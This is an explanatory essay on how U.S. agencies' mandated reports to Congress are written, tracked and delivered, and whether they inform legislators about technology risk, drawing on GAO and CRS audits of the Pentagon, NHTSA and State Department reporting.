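# Do Mandated Agency Reports Inform Legislators About Technology Risk?

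## What a mandated report is and how it travels from law to reader

A mandated report is a report, plan, study or notification that a law, or a legislative committee's written direction, requires a government agency to send to the legislature. U.S. federal agencies must send Congress thousands of these documents every year, on subjects ranging from the closing of a farm conservation office to the deployment of autonomous weapons. The provision that mandates a report is called a reporting requirement. A requirement may produce a single report, a new report every year, or none if the event that triggers it never happens.

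Two offices that work for Congress have done most of the official research on the mandated-report system. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) provides members and committees with non-partisan analysis, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf. According to CRS's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), Congress relies largely on information from the executive branch when overseeing it. So the people who run a programme usually also write the account of it that legislators receive, including what could go wrong.

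Marchsteiner (2021) explains in *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* that a reporting requirement in a statute binds the agency. Many other requirements appear in committee reports, which explain bills, and these do not bind the agency unless a statute adopts their wording. Agencies may comply with them anyway to stay on good terms with their committee of jurisdiction, the committee responsible for the agency or subject.

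### Four kinds of report

The Congressional Research Service sorts requirements into notifications, descriptive reports, plans, and studies or evaluations.

An official sends a notification shortly before or after taking some action. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, requires many of them. The fiscal 2019 NDAA let the Secretary of the Navy waive a limit on a ship's overseas deployment if the Secretary notified the defence committees in writing of the waiver, the expected end of the deployment and the reasons for extending it. Some officials must also wait after notifying Congress before they act, which gives Congress time to object. In an example from GAO (1981), the Secretary of Defense could not spend money on military reserve facilities costing more than $175,000 until 30 days after notifying Congress.

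Descriptive reports cover what an agency has done. Since 2012, the Pentagon has had a directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior officials to approve certain systems before they are fielded. But DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials had said little publicly about which weapons had been reviewed or what the outcomes were. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA therefore requires a recurring report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

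A plan commits an agency to a timetable, or at least a method. In 2017 Congress told the Department of Veterans Affairs to automate decisions on education-benefit claims as far as possible, using rules "with little human intervention". The department had 180 days to send Congress its plan for doing so.

Mandated studies deal with subjects that nobody yet understands well. The fiscal 2019 NDAA created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to review advances in AI and report its findings and recommendations to Congress and the President. GAO describes a much earlier study, which the Energy Security Act ordered from the White House science office and the National Academy of Sciences, on how burning fossil fuels would affect atmospheric carbon dioxide. The same Act authorised some of the synthetic-fuel projects whose emissions the study had to consider.

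These kinds of report overlap, and many descriptive reports also contain recommendations. The distinction still matters for technology risk because a hazard the agency hasn't acted on doesn't naturally belong in a notification or a list of past actions. A legislator who wants to hear about such a hazard has to order a study or add a question about it to another reporting requirement.

### What a requirement specifies

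Section 1066 shows the usual parts of a reporting mandate. It requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the congressional defense committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and another is due every year after that. The report must include a comprehensive list of the weapons concerned. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the first report covers whatever periods the Secretary judges relevant. The report may be unclassified with a classified annex, which only cleared readers can see.

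Congress makes a choice about each of these parts, and the Congressional Research Service found that those choices vary widely from one law to the next. Some provisions ask only for a "status update". Others list components and subcomponents at length, which makes it harder for an agency to skip an awkward point but also makes the report more work. Definitions can matter as much as the list of contents. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international discussions have produced no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's directive supplies its own.

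Most reports required by the laws of 2017 and 2018 went to named committees or their leaders. The next most common recipient was Congress as a whole. These reports often reach fewer people, because they generally go on to a single committee in each chamber. A report on a technology that interests the defence, commerce and health committees could easily reach only one of them. Congress sometimes adds the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, as a recipient and orders a review of the agency's report. This review is the only outside check on a report's contents among the standard parts of a reporting requirement. A 2018 law, for example, gave GAO 180 days to review a strategy on surface transportation security inspectors.

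Deadlines are set as calendar dates or as a period after some event. A calendar date is predictable, but if Congress passes the law late, the agency has less time to prepare the report. A period that starts at enactment avoids this problem. If the period starts with an event that only the agency can see, such as a waiver or a contract award, committee staff may not know that a report is due. Some reports have no definite due date. Entries in the Clerk of the House's *Reports to Be Made to Congress* (2023) include "From time to time", "Periodically" and "When advisable".

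Congress can also withhold money until it receives a report, instead of setting a deadline. The fiscal 2018 NDAA barred the Army from committing more than half of that year's funds for upgrading its M113 vehicles until it had delivered a report on its upgrade strategy. This funding restriction gives the agency its own reason to finish the report.

One-time reports were the largest group in those two years. Among recurring reports, annual and quarterly ones were the most common. Some requirements expire on a set date, and those in appropriations acts generally lapse with the fiscal year, although Congress often includes them again.

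### Through the Department of Defense

The process that follows enactment is easiest to see at the Department of Defense, because Congress ordered GAO to examine it there. For *Defense Management* (2022), GAO auditors interviewed officials from 11 parts of the department that together handled more than 80 percent of its reporting requirements in fiscal 2020. They found six faults, spread across the whole process.

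When a few lines like section 1066 become law, officials first have to find them. The department's legislative affairs office searched the defence acts and their accompanying committee reports for anything that ordered a report. Its officials told GAO that finding and assigning the requirements took three to six months, and six months uses up a 180-day deadline. The armed services and other components had learned not to wait, so they searched the same documents themselves. Seven of the 11 said they could do their part in days or weeks.

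Next the office assigned each requirement to a component, and it often picked the wrong one. Officials in one component thought the office got more than 90 percent right, but officials in three others told GAO they typically contested 10 to 20 percent, 10 to 25 percent, and 25 to 50 percent of the assignments they received. They blamed ambiguous wording in the law, among other things. The parties settled these disputes by email, and the official record kept only the outcome, so a later reader could not tell whether two offices had the same task by mistake or on purpose.

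The component then assigned an office to write the report. The third fault GAO found was at this stage, where nobody tracked the work in one place. Legislative affairs staff typed each requirement by hand into a tracking system more than 20 years old. The Army, the Navy and the Secretary's own office ran other systems that could not exchange data with it, so their staff copied the entries across. Five of the 11 components also kept a spreadsheet. If a report ran late, the component decided whether to send Congress an interim one.

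The finished draft went around the department for review and signatures. The department did not regularly measure how long any step took, so the length of this review is unknown. This lack of data was another of the six faults. The department also did not consistently track whether reports were on time. About two-thirds of its active requirements depended on some other event and had no fixed due date. Each report had an estimate of its cost on the cover, but the estimate left out the work of finding and assigning the requirement and of tracking, reviewing and delivering the report.

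Until the pandemic, the department delivered reports mostly on paper because it read a law on electronic copies as making paper the default. Committee staff told GAO that they had no easy way at the time to find earlier reports. After delivery, the legislative affairs office still had to close the report's entry in its system, and it did so only after seeing the transmittal letter, not a courier's receipt. A report that reached Congress on time could therefore appear late in the department's records, so lateness figures drawn from an agency's database may be too high.

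The Armed Services committees had begun to send the department spreadsheets of the requirements they had written, and the department planned to load these into its systems and deliver reports electronically. GAO judged that the plans would deal with slow identification, paper delivery and late closing. They would only partly fix wrong assignments and separate tracking systems, and would not address the missing performance data. Officials in 10 of the 11 components did not know how far the reforms went.

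GAO's study is based on interviews about process in one very large department, and other agencies may be better or worse. It does show how many things can delay a report before its candour becomes an issue.

### After delivery

A written report addressed to Congress as a whole becomes an "executive communication". As Marchsteiner describes it, clerks in each chamber log the report and publish a short abstract in the Congressional Record, and the parliamentarian's office refers it to a committee. The clerks and parliamentarians keep no copy. The committee and the agency keep the text in their files, and either may post it online. A report that goes straight to a committee may leave no public trace. Staff sometimes find it easier to confirm that a report arrived than to get a copy.

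### How many there are, and why nobody has a full list

GAO counted 2,680 reporting requirements in fiscal 1980, which produced about 4,000 reports a year at a cost the agencies put above $80 million. For the 2017–2018 Congress, the Congressional Research Service found 3,359 newly enacted requirements, more than half of them in two National Defense Authorization Acts and two appropriations laws. These figures do not show a trend, because the 1980 count covers all requirements in force, while the later one covers two years of new ones, including many short-lived notifications about spending. The Department of Defense's own series is better evidence of growth, with new requirements rising from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020.

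The nearest thing to an official inventory is *Reports to Be Made to Congress*, which the Clerk of the House publishes each year under a House rule. It gives each report's nature, legal authority and expected date. The 2026 edition covers laws up to Public Law 119–47, the 47th law of the 119th Congress. For *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026), the Congressional Data Coalition, a group that promotes open legislative data, extracted 3,297 reporting requirements from that edition. Congress enacted slightly more than that in 2017 and 2018 alone.

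Expired requirements explain part of the gap, and the Clerk's counting rule explains the rest. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach*, a discussion with the technologist who did the extraction, notes that the Clerk includes only reports that the law addresses to the House or Senate and leaves out those addressed to committees. Reports to committees are the most common kind. Agencies keep their own lists but do not publish them.

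Searching the laws directly can also miss reporting requirements. Congress may order a strategy, an assessment, a certification or a briefing without using the word "report", and it puts many of its orders in committee documents. Requirements have no unique number that identifies them across the different records. In 1981 GAO called an exact count of the reports "virtually impossible". CRS researchers searched every public law of 2017 and 2018 with a long list of keywords and still warned that their total was incomplete.

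Since late 2023, readers have also been able to look for the reports themselves on GovInfo, the website of the Government Publishing Office (GPO). The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, which Congress passed as part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA, requires agencies to deposit most mandated reports with GPO, which publishes them there. By May 2026 the collection held more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies, according to GPO. It includes a downloadable table of when each report was due and when it came in, though *Congressionally Mandated Reports*, GPO's guide to the collection, explains that the agencies supply the due dates. Of the deposited reports, 395 match nothing on the Clerk's list. The collection contains only what agencies have sent, so readers cannot use it to identify missing reports.

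### Six conditions

A mandated report must meet six conditions to inform legislators about a risk. The agency must deliver it. It must be on time, which in practice means before Congress decides the matter, not just by the statutory deadline. It must be accessible, meaning that the members and staff who need it can find it and are allowed to read it. It must be accurate, which includes not omitting the main hazard. Somebody in Congress must read it, and somebody must use it in a hearing, a bill, a budget or a deliberate decision not to act.

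The conditions form a chain, so a report that fails any one of them has not done its job. Some are much easier to study than others. Delivery and timing can be studied from recorded dates, and researchers have done so for decades. GAO's 1981 study drew on a database of requirements reaching back to 1789, but GAO stated that it had not tried to assess the quality of the reports, whether anyone used them, or their effect on legislation.

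## Theory: why legislators ask for reports and why agencies may not inform them

GAO could count reports and compare dates, but whether a report is accurate and whether anyone uses it depend on what its writers and readers stand to gain. Political scientists and economists have studied both questions since the early 1980s, though usually in work on oversight in general, or on salesmen, rather than on mandated reports.

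### The delegation problem

Congress delegates a subject to an agency because the agency can hire full-time specialists. The agency then knows more about the subject than the legislators who oversee it. This gap can do harm because officials may not pass on everything they know. An agency's budget and powers depend partly on what Congress believes about its programmes, so officials can gain or lose by what they tell it.

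Congress has sources other than agencies, including its own research offices, universities and companies. But *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* (Richardson 2019) notes that the executive branch is often the only source on a policy question, for instance when the facts are secret or exist only in the internal deliberations of agency experts. Congress hasn't made up for this by spending more on itself either, since the legislative branch's budget, adjusted for inflation, was lower in fiscal 2017 than in 2007.

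Agency experts also rarely speak to Congress directly. The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the President's staff, coordinates much of what agencies tell Congress. *Congressional Reporting Requirements* (Pray 2005) explains that each level of the chain of command must approve a report before a cabinet secretary or the President gives final approval. Some of these reviewers may have reasons to soften an engineer's account of a hazard. Congress has sometimes passed "independent-reporting requirements", which let an agency report without White House review. Richardson wants more of these requirements, but they would not change the agency's own interest in what its reports say.

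Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two camps of scholars. One assumes that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up. The other assumes that oversight is enough to prevent this. Mandated reports fit the second view poorly, because the agency under oversight writes them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

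*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) is the best-known account of how Congress watches agencies. In what it calls police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for departures from what it intended. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and waits for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take time and often find problems that no voter minds, while complaints come from constituents who will be grateful for help.

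A mandated report is a form of police-patrol oversight, because Congress asks for it before anyone has complained. It takes Congress little effort, since the agency does most of the work of preparing it.

The fire-alarm system works poorly for risks that have no victims yet. Hall and Miler (2008) describe the people who sound the alarm as "disaffected interests". MacDonald and McGrath (2016) add that committees also respond to bureaucratic failure. A technology that hasn't failed yet produces neither. Most of the people it might harm don't know they are at risk, although a whistleblower, a scientist or a rival company might complain on their behalf. If the fire-alarm account is right, legislators will hear little about such a risk and will have no political reason to open a report on it.

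On the police-patrol account, the same report could be the main way Congress learns of the risk, provided that someone in Congress routinely monitors the agency. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a study by Elaine Kamarck, which found Congress less and less willing to do this anticipatory monitoring. MacDonald and McGrath point to research showing that committees still spend considerable resources watching agencies. Both findings could be true, since a busy committee can still pass over a subject that nobody has complained about.

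A published report could also help people outside Congress raise the alarm. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024) describes reporting requirements as serving audiences outside the agency, which need not mean Congress alone. In 2005, Pray found nobody in the literature who suggested that these reports might benefit the public. For a hazard without victims, an outside expert who reads the report may be the nearest thing to a fire alarm, but only if the expert can get a copy.

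### When silence gives the agency away

If a committee does read its reports, can it work out what an agency has left out? Milgrom (1981) studied this question in *Good News and Bad News* using a model of a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He may report or conceal each piece, but he can't lie, because of product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws. Milgrom showed that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

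Suppose, for example, that an agency wants its committee to think a risk is small. The true probability of an accident is 1, 4, 8 or 15 percent, each equally likely, and the agency knows which. If the committee took silence to mean the average, 7 percent, an agency with a 1 or 4 percent risk would speak up to correct it. Silence would then imply a risk of 8 or 15 percent, an average of 11.5, so an agency with an 8 percent risk would speak up too. Only an agency with a 15 percent risk would stay quiet, and the committee could infer that risk from its silence.

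Milgrom's general proof is short. Let θ be the product's quality, x everything the salesman knows, and r(x) the report he chooses. He could always disclose everything, so his chosen report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

Both sides average to E[θ] over all possible values of x, because a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average. If one quantity is never below another and their averages are the same, the two must be equal. So the report can't have raised the buyer's estimate above the truth.

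This result requires that the buyer can check the salesman's claims and tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom pointed out that this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He left open the case where the buyer can't tell how much data the salesman has. Economists later found that in that case the salesman may reveal good news and hide bad news.

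To see why, suppose that half the time the agency in the example hasn't studied the hazard. When it reports nothing, the committee can't tell whether it doesn't know the risk or is hiding it. Agencies that know of a 1, 4 or 8 percent risk still report it, but the one that knows of a 15 percent risk keeps quiet. After hearing nothing, the committee's best estimate is 8.6 percent, because four silent agencies in five don't know the risk (which averages 7 percent) and one in five is hiding a 15 percent risk. If precautions are worth their cost only above 10 percent, the committee takes none, although it would have taken them if it had known the risk was 15 percent.

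These examples assume that the agency wants to look safe. An agency that wants a bigger budget to fight a hazard may instead leave out reassuring results.

The salesman can also be truthful but vague. In Milgrom's model, a sceptical buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard infers that it barely exceeds it. Committee staff could read an assurance that a risk is "within acceptable limits" in the same way, if they had the time and were suspicious enough. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he saw. He isn't fooled, but he learns less. This case is relevant to agency reports because of their length. Pray recounts that a House task force on foreign-aid reports, led by Representative Lee Hamilton in the late 1980s, found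 many of them "too voluminous to be read".

Most technology-risk reports are closer to the case where an agency can safely stay silent, because both of Milgrom's conditions fail. The agency may honestly not have looked for a new technology's hazards, and outsiders usually don't have the test results. By contrast, an official who signs a waiver knows about it and leaves a record, so a missing notification can be proved. A statement that officials judge a risk to be low is an opinion, which is much harder to check than a fact.

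A reporting requirement helps a little because it sets a date by which the committee should have heard from the agency, but someone still has to notice when no report arrives. *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that California's agencies may never have filed about 30 percent of the recurring reports they owe, and finds that legislatures rarely police missing reports.

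The wording of the requirement can help more. If the agency must list the tests it ran and their results, it has to lie to hide a problem it found, not just leave it out. The risk of being caught depends on someone with access to the records checking the report. Preferably the agency wouldn't hire that person, unlike in Gujarat, India, where factories once hired their own pollution auditors.

### Reports that work without readers

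On another view, it hardly matters whether Congress reads the reports. One version holds that reporting requirements are useful because they change what an agency does before it submits the report. The Congressional Research Service notes that ordering a plan can force officials to deal with something they would otherwise put off. Having to notify Congress can also discourage them from doing things that might provoke a new law.

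Reports can also settle disagreements in Congress. The Congressional Research Service observes that when members disagree about giving the executive a power, they can grant it on condition that officials report how they use it. Pray traces the modern popularity of reporting requirements to the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which lets the President take certain military actions without approval as long as the President promptly reports them. By one estimate, Congress added 200 new reports in the 1960s and nearly 800 in the 1970s. Hamilton was more critical, calling a report "an easy out or a face-saving measure" for a member without the votes to pass a proposal, and a requirement adopted for that reason has served its purpose once the bill passes.

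The history of attempts to cut reports fits this account fairly well. According to Pray, the White House budget office proposed dropping about 200 reports in 1982, and committees agreed to 77. In 1986 it identified 240, and the final law affected 25. President Clinton's list of 400 shrank to 187 in the 1998 Act, and Congress soon restored many of the reports it had cut. Members seem to have valued reports that agencies thought useless. But members may also have kept the reports because they read them, or because the agencies made a poor case for cutting them, which was GAO's explanation for the 1986 result.

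*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023), a study of two oversight committees, treats oversight as both a symbol and a signal. Oversight reassures the public that legislators are doing their job. It also takes time to collect information, so the time a committee spends on a subject shows how much it wants a change in policy. In the earlier formal model of signalling in *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* (Cameron and Rosendorff, 1993), hearings can show an agency how likely the committee is to go to the trouble of passing a bill to overrule it. The model also has an equilibrium in which the agency learns nothing from hearings.

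A reporting requirement looks like a weak signal by this standard. The committee only has to write a few lines of text, and the agency bears most of the expense. Congress writes so many of these requirements that an agency can't infer much from one more. Repeated phone calls from staff about a late report would be better evidence that a committee cares.

Scholars disagree about whether any of this changes how agencies behave. Selin and Moore see little evidence that congressional review makes agencies more responsive, and they cite research in which review led officials to supply "ambiguous, biased, or inaccurate information". Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that oversight has a significant effect on agencies. Both works discuss oversight as a whole, so neither settles whether reports in particular change agencies' behavior.

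### What would tell the views apart

If reports inform legislators, an alarming report should lead to different hearings, amendments or budgets than a reassuring one under the same requirement, and staff should follow up on reports that don't arrive. If the benefit comes from attention inside the agency, the agency should change its conduct between the passage of the law and the due date, whether or not anyone in Congress opens the report. If the requirement was a bargain, it should appear where a stronger proposal failed, and a missing report should cause little concern.

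A committee that cares about a subject tends both to order reports on it and to legislate on it, so finding that Congress legislates more on subjects it has ordered reports about wouldn't show that the reports inform it. A recurring report is a better test, because its contents change from year to year while the requirement stays the same.

A mention of a report in a hearing doesn't prove that legislators learned from it. Selin and Moore quote a congressional staff member from an earlier study, who said that information is "used to make a case" and not to help people decide. A change in a member's or committee's position after a report is better evidence of learning.

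California's unfiled reports are evidence against the informing view, at least for those requirements, and are consistent with the bargaining view. They give little support to the idea that requirements focus attention inside the agency, since a report nobody wrote probably didn't lead many people there to think about its subject. However, Ho and colleagues counted a report as unfiled when the state's database had no filing date for it, and some of those dates may be missing because of bad record-keeping.

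### What a report is worth: an example

A report can quickly lose its value, as a hypothetical example shows. A committee can require a safeguard that costs 10 and completely prevents a harm of 100, and there is a 5 percent chance that the hazard is real. Without more information, the committee doesn't act, because the safeguard would prevent 5 worth of harm on average, which is less than its cost.

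Now suppose the committee gets a perfect report. If there is no hazard, nothing changes. If there is one, the committee spends 10 to avoid a loss of 100, which saves 90. A hazard exists 5 percent of the time, so the report saves 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 on average.

A more realistic agency might disclose a real hazard 40 percent of the time, deliver its report on time half the time, and have it read half the time. All three would happen in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 percent of cases, and the average saving would fall to 0.45. A report that costs more than that to produce isn't worth ordering for the information alone.

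This assumes that every report reaches people who are allowed to read it, and that the committee always acts when it reads a timely warning. It also assumes that candour, timing and reading are independent, which they may not be. If the late reports are the same ones that nobody reads, half of all reports are both on time and read, and the saving doubles to 0.9. If every candid report misses the deadline because officials argue over it, the saving is zero.

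The example has no false alarms. If the agency also warned of a hazard in about 19 percent of the cases where there was none, only one warning in ten would be correct, and the committee would do no better by acting on warnings than by ignoring them.

The calculation also leaves out any effect the report has inside the agency. If writing the report led officials to install the safeguard themselves in a fifth of the cases with a real hazard, it would save 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, even if nobody in Congress read it. That is twice what the committee gains in the realistic case.

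## Compliance counts: how many reports arrive, and how late

The example above assumed that half of all reports arrive on time, but counts of real reports show very different shares. One safety agency met 2 of 17 deadlines, while the State Department recently sent Congress about 70 percent of its international agreements on time. These figures are hard to compare because each depends on who recorded the dates and whether anyone had a full list of what was due.

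### All agencies, fiscal 1979

In 1980 Representative John Anderson asked GAO whether the due dates of mandated reports fit the budget calendar, and whether agencies chronically missed them. According to GAO's *Congressional Reporting Requirements in the Budget Process* (1980), the dates fit well but agencies were often very late. Of 3,065 reports, 59 percent were due in the first phase of the budget year, when committees gather information before they set spending priorities.

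To measure lateness, the auditors took 2,000 reporting requirements from the records of the Clerk of the House. They dropped 868 that weren't due in fiscal 1979 or that depended on an event nobody could date. For the other 1,132, they compared the due date with the recorded date of receipt. Only 246 reports, or 22 percent, were 0 to 30 days late. Another 320 were 31 to 180 days late, and 566, exactly half, were more than 180 days late. A report due in early January that is more than 180 days late reaches Congress in July at the earliest, when the committees have set their priorities and are working on spending bills.

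The records behind these figures were poor. The table stops at 360 days, and the auditors did not explain how they handled reports that arrived later or not at all. The Clerk's records also left out reports sent directly to committees.

A year later, GAO's *Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) repeated the lateness figures and concluded that Congress did not adequately record what it received, so a punctual report that a clerk failed to log could have counted as late. The auditors listed the tasks involved in managing mandated reports and who performed each one, and found that nobody followed up on late reports or asked readers whether the reports were useful. The Senate logged reports as they came in but had no list of what was due, so it could not tell when one was missing. The House Clerk's list of reports due did not show which committee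 should receive each one. Agencies sometimes left the date off a report or did not name the requirement it answered. At the time, the House was building a system to warn committees about reports coming due.

### Vehicle safety: 19 reports and 22 rules

GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) gives a much smaller but more reliable count, because the auditors obtained every report and the letter that accompanied it to Congress. It covers the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles on US roads. The auditors listed the 19 reports and 22 rules that two transport laws, passed in 2012 and 2015, required of the agency. They checked this list against one from NHTSA, then compared the date on each report's letter with the deadline in the law.

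By April 2022 NHTSA had completed all 19 reports. Seventeen of them had deadlines, and it met two. The other 15 were between two months and almost three and a half years late. A report on sending recall alerts directly to vehicles, for example, was due in December 2016 and went to Congress in May 2020.

The nineteen items are requirements, not individual reports. One requirement covered three reports with three deadlines, and another covered two. A third called for a report every year from December 2016. Officials told the auditors that they had delivered at least two of these annual reports informally, but they produced letters only for 2018, 2019 and 2020, so the only evidence for the earlier ones is the officials' statement.

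The agency did much worse on rules. It had finished 6 of the 22, and some of those were years late. It had published proposals for 7 more, started work on 6 and not started 3. An agency can finish a report largely on its own research, but a rule has to go through public comment, and political appointees can stop it at any point. Of the 47 rulemakings NHTSA began between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020, 42 were deregulatory.

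A late report can also delay a rule. The 2015 law ordered a report on event data recorders, which store information about a vehicle around the time of a crash, and tied the deadline for a related rule to the report's completion. The report was due in December 2016, but NHTSA sent it in September 2018. That moved the rule's deadline to September 2020, and the agency still hadn't finished the rule in April 2022. Staff told the auditors that the report got a longer, closer review because it would support a rule. Nobody has suggested that NHTSA stalled on purpose, but under a law written this way, an agency can postpone its own duty to regulate by finishing a report late.

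The auditors examined four of the reports to find out why they were late. Officials blamed the complexity of the subject for three, the review process for three, and a shortage of staff or other resources for two. For a report on whether heavy trucks needed new crash standards, officials found that existing crash data were insufficient. Staff and contractors had to collect more, partly from local authorities, and the report was about a year late.

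NHTSA's procedures allowed three to four months for reviewing a draft: 15 days for colleagues, 15 for the agency's head, and 60 to 90 for the Secretary of Transportation and the White House budget office. They set no timetable for the research and writing. Senior officials said their offices planned that work anyway, while the staff who wrote the four reports said they hadn't. GAO recommended that the agency schedule the whole process. This is sensible advice, although four late reports, with no punctual ones for comparison, aren't enough to establish that poor scheduling caused the delays. By March 2025 NHTSA had a dashboard that timed reviews, but GAO found that it still didn't seem to cover drafting.

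### A report on unfinished rules

Members of Congress had been writing to NHTSA about the unfinished rules since 2018. Congress then ordered another report in the 2021 infrastructure law, which required the Secretary of Transportation to report on each unfinished rule at least twice a year and explain why the agency had missed its deadline. The first report was due in May 2022.

The February 2024 edition explained why most of the overdue rules from the 2012 and 2015 laws were late. GAO found that for about half of them it also described work done between the formal stages, which Congress had not been getting before. The next edition, NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report*, gives their status as of December 2024, ten months later instead of six.

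Some of NHTSA's explanations would help a legislator. The 2015 law requires that drivers be able to reset tyre-pressure monitors after fitting tyres of a different size, but not in a way that stops the monitors from detecting a dangerously soft tyre. NHTSA presents these two requirements together and reports that it is still working out how to implement them. Congress could settle that by amending the law. Other explanations are no help. For several rules, NHTSA's stated reason is that work on other required rules took longer than expected.

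The report's headline figure is 38 completed mandates out of 57. For the 2012 and 2015 laws alone, it is 34 out of 46, or 74 percent. Less than three years earlier, the auditors had found 27 percent. Some of the increase is progress, since the agency reports finishing 37 final rules in three years. But the auditors also used a different denominator, which left out rules that involved no real policy decision, minor changes, and rules that the law allowed but did not require. NHTSA told them that it counted 46 mandates but did not give them its list or criteria.

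The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) gives both counts in the same paragraph without explaining the difference. A member of Congress reading it could easily conclude that the agency had gone from 6 rules to 38.

Some people in Congress may not know that the December 2024 report exists. GAO's page tracking its recommendations stated that, as of 21 January 2026, NHTSA had not issued another status report since February 2024. In March 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service cited the December 2024 edition as the most recent. Either GAO overlooked that report, or NHTSA published it without formally sending it to Congress. The law calls for at least two reports a year, but by March 2026 the newest was 15 months old. NHTSA's staff reportedly fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, which may partly explain the delay.

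### International agreements: what nobody reported

The NHTSA auditors could list every report that was due by reading two laws. No such list exists for international agreements, because each agreement creates a new duty to report and only the executive branch knows when it has signed one.

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after a Senate subcommittee discovered military agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. The Act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of almost every binding international agreement within 60 days after it took effect. Treaties sent to the Senate for approval were exempt. The agreements cover a great deal of risky technology, including nuclear cooperation and weapons programmes.

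To find out how many agreements Congress never received, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, sued the State Department under the Freedom of Information Act. They obtained 5,689 of the one-page memos that accompany agreements to Congress. The department told the court that these were all of its unclassified memos from January 1989 to January 2017. The researchers then compared the memos with three collections of agreements. The largest was HeinOnline, a commercial database that drew heavily on agreements a law librarian had collected from the State Department and the National Archives.

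HeinOnline held the text of 2,027 agreements for which there was no memo. Across all the collections there were 2,361 such agreements, or 29 percent of the total when added to the memos. The share was 17 percent for defence, 23 percent for nonproliferation, 24 percent for science, space and technology, and 45 percent for finance and trade.

A missing memo doesn't prove that Congress never got the agreement. One reason is that some of the agreements did not have to be reported. The researchers drew a random sample of 92 and found that 20 percent were treaties that the Senate had approved, 9 percent weren't binding, and 2 percent only carried out an earlier agreement. They thought another 20 percent might be too minor to count, but had little confidence in that figure. If these shares hold for the 2,027 agreements, the department should have reported about 1,400 of them, or about 1,000 without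 the minor ones.

The department may also have sent the agreement and lost the memo. Hathaway and colleagues list some striking gaps, including the 2014 security agreement that kept almost 10,000 US troops in Afghanistan and an agreement on the F/A-18 fighter programme. But a government lawyer told them that staff had misfiled the first and sent the second with the wrong memo. Memos for several Afghan aid agreements turned up when the office moved. The most alarming examples are therefore weak evidence that Congress wasn't told, and many of the more ordinary gaps may have similar explanations.

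Still, some agreements certainly went unreported. In 2004 a House committee learned that the State Department had failed to send Congress more than 600 agreements, some dating back to 1997. Lawyers at the Office of the US Trade Representative have argued that their own approval procedure lets them bypass the State Department's, which may explain part of the gap in reporting trade agreements. Hathaway and colleagues conclude that Congress apparently did not receive well over a thousand agreements that it should have. Since nobody knows how many memos the department lost, that figure is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate.

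The researchers also interviewed more than a dozen current and former government lawyers, who generally attributed the failures to neglect rather than concealment. At one point in the early 2000s, the treaty office had only two lawyers. One lawyer there discovered that the office had not sent Congress any classified agreements for at least a couple of years. Most of the lawyers interviewed had worked in the system they were describing, so they may not be impartial, but neglect is a believable explanation when two lawyers handle hundreds of agreements a year.

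### The 2022 reform and its first audit

In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026), Duncan Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the treaty office, credits this study and another by the same researchers with prompting Congress to pass the reform. Congress included it in the defence law it passed in December 2022, and the reform took effect in September 2023.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* (2023), the State Department must now report every month, and must report each agreement twice, after signature and after it takes effect. It must also report non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. Other agencies have 15 days to send their agreements to the State Department, and GAO must audit the results every three years. Non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department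 or the intelligence agencies are exempt, so a non-binding understanding between two defence ministries about a new weapon would normally not have to be reported.

The first audit, GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), covered the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 221 on time and 90, or 29 percent, late at one stage or both. The late ones missed an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Officials concluded one agreement on 4 November 2024, and Congress heard about it about five months later, at the end of March 2025.

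Of the 90 late items, 76 were reported late in the final 12 months. The audit covered only items from after the new rules took effect, so few of them could have become late in the first months. The higher count in the final 12 months is therefore not evidence that timeliness declined.

The auditors' method probably understates the problem. They built their database from what the State Department had sent to Congress, so it omits agreements that agencies never passed on and agreements from early 2025 that were already overdue when the period ended. They also left out classified agreements.

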